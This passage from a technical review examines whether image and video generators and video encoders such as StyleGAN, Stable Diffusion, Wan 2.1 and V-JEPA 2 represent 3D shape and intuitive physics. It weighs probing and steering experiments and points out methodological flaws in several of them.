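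With this offset, StyleGAN's depth maps differed from ZoeDepth's by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four specialised depth networks. This comparison favours StyleGAN because the researchers fitted the offset to ZoeDepth's output. A second offset produced maps of surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. These maps were less accurate than those from specialised networks, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050.

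Two other results are harder to explain as imitation of the labels. The brightness of each point in a picture is roughly the surface's own colour (albedo) multiplied by the light falling on it (shading). The researchers searched for the albedo and shading offsets independently, yet multiplying the two resulting maps came closer to the original picture than multiplying the maps from the network that had supplied the labels. StyleGAN's maps also varied less than those of specialised networks when the researchers changed only the lighting in a room.

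As a control, Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture and found none, so StyleGAN cannot perform just any transformation. An arbitrary recolouring, unrelated to the scene, would have been a fairer comparison, because a depth map recolours the picture without moving anything in it, while a swap moves everything. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN produces these maps partly because they are useful for drawing, but finding an offset does not test this. Their work is still the best evidence that a generator can acquire depth information from pictures alone, at least for one kind of room.

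### Recovering surfaces with a small adapter

Most generators have no code like StyleGAN's in which a single offset does the job. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, used a method that works on several designs, called low-rank adaptation. A layer normally multiplies its input a by a large table of weights W. The adapter adds a second term, made from two much thinner tables B and C:

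output = Wa + BCa

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and C has 8 rows, so together they hold only 16,000. The researchers kept W fixed and trained B and C until the generator produced a map of depth, surface normals, albedo or shading instead of a picture. In Stable Diffusion, their standard adapter increased the number of weights by 0.17%.

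The method worked on Stable Diffusion, StyleGAN and VQGAN, which differ in design. On real photographs, the surface normals from Stable Diffusion were wrong by 20.3° on average, compared with 18.9° for the specialised network that had supplied the training labels.

Unlike a linear probe, an adapter changes the computation inside the network, so it may itself have learned some of the skill it reveals. When Du and colleagues attached the same adapter to an untrained copy of Stable Diffusion's network, it failed, so the adapter cannot do the whole task alone. This control does not show how much the adapter contributes, because a trained generator certainly represents edges, textures and objects, and the adapter might compute surface directions from those.

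The following comparison shows the average error in surface normals for different numbers of labelled pictures:

| Labelled pictures | Linear probe | Adapter | Retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1° | 27.7° | 34.4° |
| 1,000 | 28.5° | 22.2° | 25.2° |
| 4,000 | 28.5° | 20.3° | 28.0° |
| 16,000 | 28.2° | 21.3° | 27.4° |

Du and colleagues think the linear probe does poorly because the information is spread over many layers and each probe reads only one. Another possibility is that the adapter learns part of the task from the labels, which would fit the growth in its lead over the probe from 1.4° with 250 pictures to 8.2° with 4,000. But the extra pictures could equally help the adapter find information that was already in the model. A control like the one Hewitt and Liang devised for language networks, using maps that follow an arbitrary rule, could help separate these possibilities.

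Du and colleagues also recovered surfaces from DINOv2, an image network that does not generate pictures, with an error of 19.7° after adding an adapter and a linear output layer. So the method detects good visual features, whether or not the network learned them for generating images. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how generators use this information when producing images.

Better generators tended to give better maps of shape. The clearest comparison is between versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which share a design. Later versions gave more accurate surface normals. The researchers also compared three face generators. They measured picture quality with a score called FID, which is lower when generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones.

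| Face generator | FID | Surface-normal error | Depth error | Shading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 20.0° | 0.182 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | 3.62 | 16.9° | 0.153 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 15.3° | 0.134 | 0.0125 |

Generators that draw better pictures give more accurate maps of depth and surface normals, but slightly less accurate maps of shading. A version of StyleGAN-XL trained on much more varied pictures drew poorly and gave poor maps of every property. The researchers scored each of these generators on its own pictures, and the labelling networks probably make more mistakes on badly drawn ones. Those mistakes would produce some of the correlation between picture quality and map accuracy even if all the generators represented shape equally well.

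### Wrong shadows and inconsistent perspective

Even if image generators represent the shape of a scene, they do not always draw it correctly. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) found systematic errors. They captioned real photographs of rooms and streets and had several generators draw pictures from the captions. They then trained a classifier to tell the real pictures from the generated ones by their pixels, and kept only the pictures it misclassified. This removed pictures that could be identified by textures or other small-scale artefacts.

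The researchers then trained three more classifiers without the pictures themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the last only a map of the perspective at each point. They scored each one by how often it rated a generated picture as more likely to be fake than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. On pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective classifier 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The generated training data came only from Kandinsky 3's pictures. The classifiers also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

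A classifier could succeed without finding any error, for example if generated rooms contained fewer lines than real ones. Sarkar and colleagues found that such simple statistics help identify generated images, but less well than their classifiers do. They also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the classification, and these often contained visible mistakes, such as two chairs in one room whose shadows implied different lamps. Such errors persisted beyond the generators of 2023. *ControlVP* (2025) presents a tool that lets users correct building outlines that should be parallel but converge on different points, and gives examples from several image generators.

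A generator can make such errors and still represent depth, because correct perspective demands much more precision. Suppose that a camera at the origin maps a point at (X, Y, Z) to the position (X/Z, Y/Z) in the picture. A straight line in the scene starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c), so a point at distance s along it appears at

((X₀ + sa)/(Z₀ + sc), (Y₀ + sb)/(Z₀ + sc)).

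As s grows, this approaches (a/c, b/c). This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so all lines in the same direction must converge on the same point in the picture, however far apart they begin. The angles of two parallel roof edges on opposite sides of a street must therefore be precise enough for the lines to meet at that point. The most accurate depth probes that Chen and colleagues fitted read a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A grid this coarse can show that one house is nearer than another without determining the angle of either roof. Sarkar and colleagues do not dispute the probing results, and suggest that generators fail to turn what they represent into accurate drawing.

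### Conflicting results from video generators

A video shows the same scene from several positions, so representing the scene's shape should help a video generator more than an image generator. But Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Forcing*, conclude that video diffusion models trained only on raw video often fail to learn meaningful geometric structure. They froze one such model and trained a small network to produce depth maps from its activations, but the reconstructions looked meaningless.

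This evidence is too limited to support the word "often". The model is small, with seven layers, and Wu and colleagues present the result as a picture rather than a score. They trained the depth reader from scratch for 2,500 steps of four examples each. For comparison, they show good reconstructions from a version of the model trained to align its activations with those of VGGT, a network specialised in three-dimensional reconstruction. But they read the aligned model's activations with VGGT's own depth reader, which was already trained, so the two reconstructions differ in the reader as well as in the model.

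Aligning the model with VGGT improved the generated videos. The standard measure of video error fell from 364 to 243 over 256 frames, and viewers' average rating of scene continuity rose from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 5. This suggests that the original model lacked something useful. Aligning it instead with DINOv2, which learned from separate images, cut the error to 297, slightly more than half the reduction achieved with VGGT. Better geometry therefore may not fully explain the gains.

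Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, which tested several networks with the same reader. They added noise to real videos, passed them through each video generator once and recorded the activations at one layer. The reader, a four-layer network, then used the activations for four frames to predict each frame's depth, the camera's movement and the position in space of every visible point. The table gives the position errors for videos that circle a single object and for videos of larger, cluttered scenes.

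| Network | What it learned from | Error, objects | Error, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights) | Generating video | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Generating video | 0.391 | 1.306 |
| CogVideoX | Generating video | 0.485 | 1.748 |
| V-JEPA | Filling in hidden parts of video | 0.439 | 1.576 |
| DINOv2 | Separate images | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| Fast3R | Three-dimensional reconstruction | 0.262 | 1.379 |

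Fast3R was trained on the same task as the probe, and its training data included the object videos. Wan 2.1 did better on the scenes, which were new to Fast3R.

A four-layer reader can do a good deal of reconstruction by itself, and the DINOv2 result gives a rough indication of how much. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the reader had to relate the frames to one another, and it did so poorly. The much lower errors for Wan 2.1 suggest that its activations already relate the views. For depth alone, however, DINOv2 was slightly better than CogVideoX on the object videos, with an error of 0.209 against 0.231. A network can estimate depth from cues in a single picture, so a good depth map is weak evidence that the network represents one consistent three-dimensional scene.

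King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) found similar results for Google's Veo 3 in *Gen4U*, which tests whether video generators can serve as general-purpose networks for visual tasks. They kept Veo 3 frozen, gave it real videos with a generic prompt, and trained small readers on its activations. On indoor scenes, its depth estimates were off by 7.5% on average, or about 15 centimetres at 2 metres, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier result they cite for a frozen video network. Veo 3 only matched the image network DINOv2 at estimating how the camera had moved between the first and last frames, with errors of 1.10 and 1.08 respectively. Huang and colleagues found a larger lead over an image network for Wan 2.1.

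The choice of model probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. With the same reader and the same scenes, the error for CogVideoX was two-thirds higher than for Wan 2.1, though both are large generators. Size alone does not explain such differences. The 14-billion-weight version of Wan 2.1 did much better than the 1.3-billion-weight version, but the larger of two CogVideoX models did slightly worse than the smaller. Training on three-dimensional tasks did not reliably help either. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained on such tasks, had a lower error than CogVideoX on scenes (1.566) but a slightly higher one on objects (0.501).

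A researcher can also miss the information by reading the wrong layer or the wrong stage of denoising. Huang and colleagues got the best results from the middle layers in every video generator they tested, at an early timestep but not the first. *CRePE* (2026), which adds camera control to Wan 2.1, also uses the middle layers, chosen after probing every layer for the distance of points from the camera. In Veo 3, King and colleagues read depth best about 80% of the way through the network with 30% noise, and camera movement best about 75% of the way through with 60% noise. A thorough search can require many probes. *AC3D* (2024) describes 256 linear probes for camera position in a single video generator, one for each combination of 32 layers and eight noise levels.

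The type of reader also matters, but it cannot be the main reason here because King and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a depth reader of the same general design, called a dense prediction transformer. The amount of training may matter more, since a reader trained on only 10,000 examples could fail even when the activations contain depth information. King and colleagues' reader has about 23 million trainable weights, so it can compute much more than Chen and colleagues' weighted sum. Its success shows that Veo 3's activations are useful for estimating depth, but not that Veo 3 represents depth in a simple form.

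Wu and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a result about one small model. The large generators very probably contain information about three-dimensional shape. But these experiments read activations without changing them, so they give weaker evidence than the edits to Stable Diffusion that the generators use this information.

### Moving the camera

Hou and Rupprecht (2026), in *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models*, intervened while a video was being generated, changing the model's estimate of the clean video rather than its activations. Early in denoising, they took each frame of this estimate and computed its depth with MiDaS. They then calculated where every point would appear if the camera had moved, shifted the frame to match, and had the generator complete the video from there. Text prompts had produced only moderate camera movements. With this method, most of the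 generators they tested produced much larger ones, with little loss of quality. This suggests that a generator that doesn't follow a written instruction to move the camera may still be able to render the movement.

Their most informative result came from removing the depth estimates. If a camera moves sideways by t, a point at distance Z shifts by t/Z in the picture. With t = 0.2, an object at distance 2 shifts by 0.1 and one at distance 10 by 0.02. When the researchers set every distance to 1, everything in the picture shifted by 0.2, near or far. The measured results were still nearly as good as with real depth estimates, so the generators may have supplied some of the missing depth themselves. If so, they did it imperfectly, because the pictures were worse and objects looked dragged across the frame.

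The generated views also fitted together poorly. Hou and Rupprecht had five generators produce videos of a camera circling a scene, reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from the frames, and measured how much the reconstruction differed from those frames. The errors ranged from 0.184 to 0.253, against 0.091 for videos rendered from three-dimensional models. The rendered videos were easier to reconstruct, since each showed a single object. LTX-2.3 had the lowest error of the five generators, partly because its camera hardly moved.

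The generators also handled some movements better than others. When the method called for a rotation, much of the movement was a slide, but when it called for a slide, much less of the movement was a rotation. Horizontal movements raised the measured amount of motion by 111% and vertical ones by 42%. Hou and Rupprecht point out that cameras in real videos move horizontally more often than vertically. A network that calculated each view from a complete model of the scene should not favour one direction, so the generators probably rely partly on the camera movements common in their training videos.

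## Video encoders: how they represent a moving ball

Video encoders fill in hidden parts of videos without producing a finished clip. This makes them a useful comparison for generators, because drawing errors cannot obscure what the encoders represent. Most of the experiments use encoders from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families.

V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 predict activations. If f is the encoder, p the predictor, V the visible part of a video and H the hidden part, training reduces the error

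‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁,

where f̄ is the slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. VideoMAE predicts the missing pixels instead. Its encoder passes activations to a decoder, which fills in the hidden patches, and researchers discard the decoder after training. VideoMAE therefore has to preserve visual detail that V-JEPA can ignore.

### Surprise at impossible events

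IntPhys is a plausibility test made of matched pairs of computer-generated videos. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen but comes out again only in the possible video. In other pairs, the impossible video shows a cube turning into a cone or an object abruptly reversing its path. Psychologists use the same design with infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues adapted the test to V-JEPA without fitting a probe. They gave the model the first frames of a video, had it predict the activations for the following frames, and called the prediction error "surprise". The model passes on a pair of videos, one possible and one impossible, if its surprise is higher for the impossible one. V-JEPA passed on 98% of IntPhys pairs, and on 66% and 62% in two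 other tests, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. These figures are upper limits because the researchers picked the number of context frames that gave each model its best score on each physical property.

V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but stayed close to chance on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest this is because objects rarely interact in the training videos. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, while one trained on short clips of hand movements scored near chance.

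High surprise may mean only that a movement is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated the two by dropping a ball above either a solid platform or an opening:

| Scene | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

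On average, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher when the ball stopped in both scenes, which is correct over the opening but wrong over the platform. Using a surprise threshold set on separate scenes, the researchers classified 81% of the videos correctly over the opening and 27% over the platform, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, tinting a whole clip lowered the surprise of a smaller V-JEPA 2, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. The platform scenes all come from one simulator and look much alike, but they still show that surprise does not reliably measure impossibility.

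Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether a small V-JEPA's surprise rises at the place and time of the violation. The model was trained on head-camera footage from young children. They judged 150 pairs twice, once from the whole predicted part of the video and once from the affected patches alone. Early in training, the two judgments disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. But one was right on 44% of pairs and the other on 47%, and two measures that are both close to guessing will often disagree. By the end of training, they disagreed on about 11% of pairs.

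Surprise also depends on the model's short memory. *IntPhys 2* (2025), which introduces a harder version of the test, describes a ball that stays hidden for almost 200 frames. V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came back. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that the frame-by-frame surprise curves for possible and impossible videos are similar, so a little noise can determine which average is higher.

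### A jump a third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) averaged the encoders' activations at each layer over the whole video and fitted a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then jumped to about 85 to 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not do so reliably. Since VideoMAE-v2's prediction errors scarcely distinguish possible from impossible videos, an encoder can evidently contain information that its prediction errors do not reflect.

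A probe that detected shuffled frames showed a similar jump, but probes that counted objects or classified photographs did not, so the jump is not a general effect of depth. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the pattern in V-JEPA 2 and finds that plausibility is also easiest to read at intermediate depth in video generators.

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 videos to find out which physical quantities become readable at this depth. Each showed a ball rolling in a straight line under an overhead camera, in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from around the jump onward. Speed may be available so early because a fast ball changes more of the picture between frames than a slow one, whichever way it rolls.

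The direction signal also becomes less tied to particular places in the frame at this depth. In early layers, a probe fitted on one half of the frame works poorly on the other half. From about layer 8 of 24, a probe fitted this way transfers much better, and the direction can be read from a single patch. The pattern also appeared in videos of several colliding objects, but there the probes explained less than 40% of the variation in velocity (R² below 0.4).

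The researchers then tested which computation produces these signals. Attention is the step in which a layer passes information between patches. In the layers around the jump, they blocked attention between patches that were close together in space and time. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 62%, while accuracy at classifying photographs hardly changed. Both abilities therefore depend on comparing nearby patches, as expected if the network computes motion from small local changes. But they depend on it in different ways. When the researchers blocked only attention between nearby times, over a longer span, IntPhys accuracy fell to about chance while the R² for direction was still 0.83.

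### Is there a compact physics engine?

A video game's physics engine stores a few numbers for each object, including its position and velocity, and reuses them for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders instead represent physics in a distributed form that differs from task to task. However, much of their evidence is also compatible with encoders that store and reuse a few numbers, as a physics engine does.

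Joseph and colleagues argue that direction and plausibility occupy separate parts of the activations. At layer 8, the direction probes covered 136 of the 1,024 dimensions and captured 12.9% of the plausibility probes' directions. A random set of 136 dimensions would capture 13.3% on average (136/1,024), so the overlap is no more than expected by chance. They conclude that the network does not reuse direction to judge plausibility.

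Separate probe weights for direction and plausibility don't show that a network judges plausibility without using direction, because the probes are linear and the judgment need not be. Suppose a ball should be moving right (e = +1) or left (e = −1), and is seen moving right (o = +1) or left (o = −1). The event is possible when e × o = +1 and impossible when e × o = −1. If left and right are equally common, o alone does not predict whether the event is possible. A network could compute the product from the ball's direction and store it elsewhere in its activations, where a linear probe for plausibility would read only the product. The two probes would then have separate weights even though the network had used direction to compute plausibility. Disc colour in Othello has the same structure, because it depends on the product of the "mine" label and the player to move.

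Acceleration becomes readable at the same depth as velocity, but the network need not have calculated it. In the acceleration videos, the ball starts at rest and speeds up at a constant rate a for two-thirds of a second, so it travels ½at², or about 0.22a. A probe can therefore obtain the acceleration from the distance travelled. This makes the shared depth a weak argument against an engine, which might be expected to calculate velocity first.

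The last argument concerns how many dimensions encode direction. Joseph and colleagues deleted the dimensions used by one direction probe after another, much as Jiang did in other networks, until new probes failed. Around the jump, this took 40 to 50 rounds. In the last four layers, the count reached 400 dimensions, more than the number of videos in the dataset, so it cannot reflect only how the network stores direction.

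Individual neurons suggest a simpler structure. Many respond most strongly to one direction of motion and progressively less to others, and their preferred directions cover the full circle, as in parts of the visual cortex. Joseph and colleagues describe the response of each neuron to a ball moving at angle θ as

response = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ.

If this formula were exact, the responses of a thousand such neurons would still contain only two independent numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so a code can be spread over many neurons and still be compact. But the formula is only an approximation, so it does not prove that this code is compact.

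The evidence against a separate record for each object is somewhat stronger. After the jump, direction can be read from many patches at once, whereas a program with one entry per ball would need to store it only once. But many copies of a quantity could still belong to a single consistent state. The experiments do not establish whether V-JEPA 2 has a compact engine, and a world model in the sense used here does not require one.

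### Steering without a video to check

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the ball's direction of motion in the activations at layer 8. They altered the activations for videos of balls moving in all eight directions so that the probes would give 90° for every one. They then checked the result with a separate probe fitted on other videos. Its average error from the 90° target was 83° before the change. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50°, but steering with 20 probes together reduced it to 12°. Each probe has one set of weights for the sine of the angle and another for the cosine, so 20 probes cover up to 40 dimensions.

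The researchers infer that steering direction requires a coordinated change along dozens of dimensions. This is true of their method, which builds the change from probe weights, but a simpler one should work. A linear probe's reading is w·h + b, where h stands for the activations. Let m₁₈₀ be the average activations for balls moving at 180° and m₉₀ the average for balls moving at 90°. Adding m₉₀ − m₁₈₀ to the activations for a ball moving at 180° changes the reading by

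w·m₉₀ − w·m₁₈₀,

which is exactly the difference between the probe's average readings for the two directions. One vector would therefore move the average reading of any linear probe, however many neurons the code involves. The separate probe's ordinary error was about 5°, so this method should leave it about that close to the target. Karvonen used the same kind of difference between averages to change the skill of a chess network.

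A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not check the model's output. The separate probe read the same layer they had just altered, so its reading cannot show whether later layers use the direction. V-JEPA 2 cannot generate video of the ball on its new course, but it has a predictor, so researchers could alter the direction and check whether the predicted activations for later frames match those for a ball that really moves the new way. Without such a test, the experiment shows that a group of probes has found most of what another probe reads, but it does not meet the causal condition for a world model.

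*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering plausibility in a small 12-layer VideoMAE. Alam fitted a linear probe at layer 5 to classify videos as possible or impossible, then added the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α, to the activations. The probe classified every test video as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

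The same probe supplied the vector and scored the result, which makes success at layer 5 automatic:

w·(h + αw/‖w‖) = w·h + α‖w‖.

The score rises with α whether or not the network uses plausibility. Alam found that adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concluded that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before those layers, so changing them could not affect the score. The only result of adding the vector that depends on the network is that changes at earlier layers carry through to layer 5. The probe's accuracy was also 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at its peak, so this network shows no jump like V-JEPA 2's.

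### A conflicting result on harder videos

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about plausibility in *What, Where, and How*, although two of them belong to the group behind the jump result. They fitted linear probes for plausibility to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and the probes scored near chance at every layer. Probes for camera movement on the same encoders scored above 90% on the same scale.

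A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one class above a randomly chosen example of the other, so guessing gives 50%. Probes for plausibility scored 49.5% on the large version of V-JEPA 2 and 50.7% on the giant version when tested on videos that weren't used to fit them. Musa and colleagues conclude that the encoders lack a robust representation of intuitive physics.

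The most obvious difference is that Musa and colleagues used IntPhys 2, whose videos have more complex scenes and more camera movement than those in IntPhys. Both groups averaged the activations over the whole video, which probably does more harm in complex scenes. V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into 2,048 patches. If an impossible event affects ten of them, averaging shrinks its effect about 200-fold. The remaining signal may still stand out when the background is simple and fixed, but not when the scene and camera vary widely.

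The probes themselves also show signs of a problem. The plausibility probe for the large V-JEPA 2 scored only 25.8% on the examples used to fit it. A probe should do at least as well as guessing on those examples, so this score points to a fault in the fitting or scoring. The way the videos were split may have made matters worse. Musa and colleagues describe their split as stratified, which does not by itself keep clips of the same scene together. If an impossible video was used for fitting and its nearly identical possible twin is in the test set, a probe that has learned the first video's label will tend to get the second one wrong.

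Two other groups kept all clips of a scene on the same side of the split and did find a signal in V-JEPA 2. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, also tried an attentive probe, a small network that receives the patches separately and can compare them across time. They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both of its possible clips scored as more plausible than both of its impossible ones. Guessing would get about 17% of scenes right, because only one of the six ways to choose the top two clips is correct.

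| Experiment | Videos | Probe | V-JEPA 2's score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | IntPhys | Linear | about 85–95% | 50% |
| Musa and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | Linear | 50–51% | 50% |
| Hristov and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | Linear | 58% | 50% |
| Punzo and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | Linear | 39% | 17% |
| Punzo and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | Attentive | 66% | 17% |

The scores measure different things, so only their distance from guessing is comparable. They suggest that V-JEPA 2 contains some information about plausibility in the harder videos, but that a weighted sum of averaged activations recovers little of it. The results for VideoMAE still conflict. Hristov and colleagues found its second version at chance (49%), while Punzo and colleagues' linear probe of the same version got 51% of scenes right, well above the 17% expected from guessing.

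An attentive probe can find more because it has access to where and when things happen, but it can also learn part of the task from its labelled examples. A good score on IntPhys 2 also does not always depend on the order of events. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames in an earlier version of their experiments, an attentive probe on the original V-JEPA scored no lower. That probe may have relied on how the scenes looked rather than on how objects moved.

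The same researchers got clearer results from Minimal Video Pairs, a set of more natural videos in which two similar clips require opposite answers. Attentive probes on V-JEPA 2 got both clips right in 94% of pairs, compared with 48% for linear probes and 25% for guessing. Shuffling the frames sharply reduced the scores on these videos, so the probes must have used information about the order of events.

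## Video generators: speed, momentum and gravity

Researchers can change a video generator's activations and watch the finished video, a test that encoders such as V-JEPA 2 don't allow. Kneifl and colleagues ran this test on three generators with public weights: Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). All three produce a clip from its first frame and a text prompt.

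The researchers used simulated clips a little over three seconds long. In the rolling clips, one ball moves across the floor at constant speed, filmed from above. In the collision clips, two balls bounce off each other without losing energy. In the projectile clips, a ball flies along an arc under gravity that varies between clips but stays below 3% of the Earth's, so the ball never lands. Every ball has the same density, so larger balls are heavier. Without this rule, no probe could find momentum, because the clips wouldn't reveal mass.

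### Motion in a noisy clip

To record activations, the researchers compressed each clip into a latent, mixed it with random noise and passed it through the generator once. They repeated this at six noise levels. At the noisiest, −40 decibels, the noise has 10,000 times the power of the clip, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. They fitted linear probes to the average activations within a disc around the ball and, as a raw-input baseline, fitted the same kind of probe to the same disc of the input.

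The table gives R² at 0 decibels, averaged over ten layers. Each cell lists the score from the activations first, then the score from the input.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (rolling) | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Left–right direction (rolling) | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Total momentum (collision) | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
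| Angle between the balls' paths (collision) | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Gravity (projectile) | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Launch angle (projectile) | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |

Speed is fairly easy to read from the input, partly because each latent frame covers several video frames. Gravity and launch angle are much harder to read from the input, and probes on the activations did far better in all three models, by at least 0.40 even at the cleanest level. Open-Sora's activations gave no advantage over the input for direction or total momentum at 0 decibels, and its probes generally needed a cleaner input than those of the other two models.

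Kneifl and colleagues also report accurate readings of speed and direction at −40 decibels, where the baseline is at chance, and conclude that the generator constructs this information. But activations cannot contain anything about the clip that the input lacks, and the first frame doesn't show where the ball will go. The generator may instead be adding up faint traces of the ball from many positions, which a probe on an averaged latent cannot do.

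The probe's success may simply come from the placement of the disc, which the researchers centred on the ball's true position in every frame. If the activations also depend on their place in the picture, the disc's position would reveal the ball's path. To test for this, the researchers used a second disc that followed a mirror image of the path. It still gave some information about direction, though much less than the disc on the ball. However, they ran this control at 0 decibels, so the result at −40 decibels remains in doubt.

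Probes that average over the whole picture avoid the problem, and they show that the generator makes direction easier to read at moderate noise. At 0 decibels, such a probe read left–right direction from Wan's activations with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.52 from the input.

### The area around the ball

The disc covers only 1 to 2% of positions, or roughly 15 to 30 of the 1,560 in each of Wan's latent frames. For gravity, Wan's R² was 0.92 when the probe used only the disc and 0.13 when it used the whole picture. Total momentum is an exception. It depends on both balls, and probes on the whole picture predict it better in all three models.

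A probe can read gravity from a single latent frame of activations, with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81. One frame of the clean latent gave only 0.07 to 0.12. A probe on a patch of one ordinary video frame around the ball scored at chance, because such a patch contains no information about gravity. Attention passes information between all the frames of a clip, so the generator can combine the ball's positions at different times and store the result in the activations around the ball.

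The placement of the disc could matter here too. A ball that starts at height z₀ with upward speed v has, after time t, the height

z = z₀ + vt − ½gt².

Finding g exactly takes several frames, but in these clips the height late in the flight is a good clue. Given the ranges from which the researchers drew z₀, v and g, the terms containing them have variances of about 0.001, 0.033 and 0.037 square metres at the end of the clip. Height alone would therefore predict gravity with an R² of 0.037/0.071, or about 0.52, at that point and about 0.20 halfway through. A patch of video around the ball doesn't show its height, but the activations may encode it. Height alone could explain the lowest single-frame score, 0.41, but not the best, 0.81.

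In the collision clips, information about a ball's speed spreads across frames. Each ball has one speed before the impact and another after it, and probes worked best on frames in which the ball had the speed being probed. But probes could also recover the later speed from activations for frames before the impact, with 80% of the usual score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. The generator receives a noisy version of the whole clip, including the frames after the impact, so it isn't forecasting the later speed.

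### Transfer to new scenes

Probes fitted in one scene often gave wrong values in another. Of 57 tests with a new floor, object, camera angle or number of balls, 26 gave a negative R². Most of the error was in scale. When a can replaced the ball, the speed probe for CogVideoX had an R² of −3.29, although its readings correlated at 0.97 with the true speeds. Correcting the readings with one multiplier and one offset raised the R² to 0.93.

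The table gives the median R² for corrected probes, with two comparisons at the bottom.

| Test | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New floor | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Can instead of ball | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| New camera angle | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Five balls instead of two | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| All changes together | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Original scene | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
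| New probe fitted in the new scene | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Open-Sora's median fell from 0.84 to 0.30, but the last row shows that its activations still contained the information. The direction that encodes a quantity apparently changes with the look of the scene. Scores from familiar scenes would not have revealed this, because Open-Sora came much closer to the other models there. Across all three models, radius and momentum tended to transfer worst, probably because a probe has to estimate both partly from the ball's appearance.

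### Reversing a rolling ball

To test whether the generators use the information that the probes read, Kneifl and colleagues had them produce clips of a ball starting to roll sideways, with a prompt that allowed either direction. They took 52 random seeds for which the ball rolled left and regenerated those clips while pushing the activations of one layer towards "right" during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. Each position in each latent frame had its own target, taken from the weights of a probe fitted to all positions at once, and the push turned the activations about a quarter of the way towards that target. Tracking software then classified the ball's motion in the finished clips.

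| Outcome | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for right, no push: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push left: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

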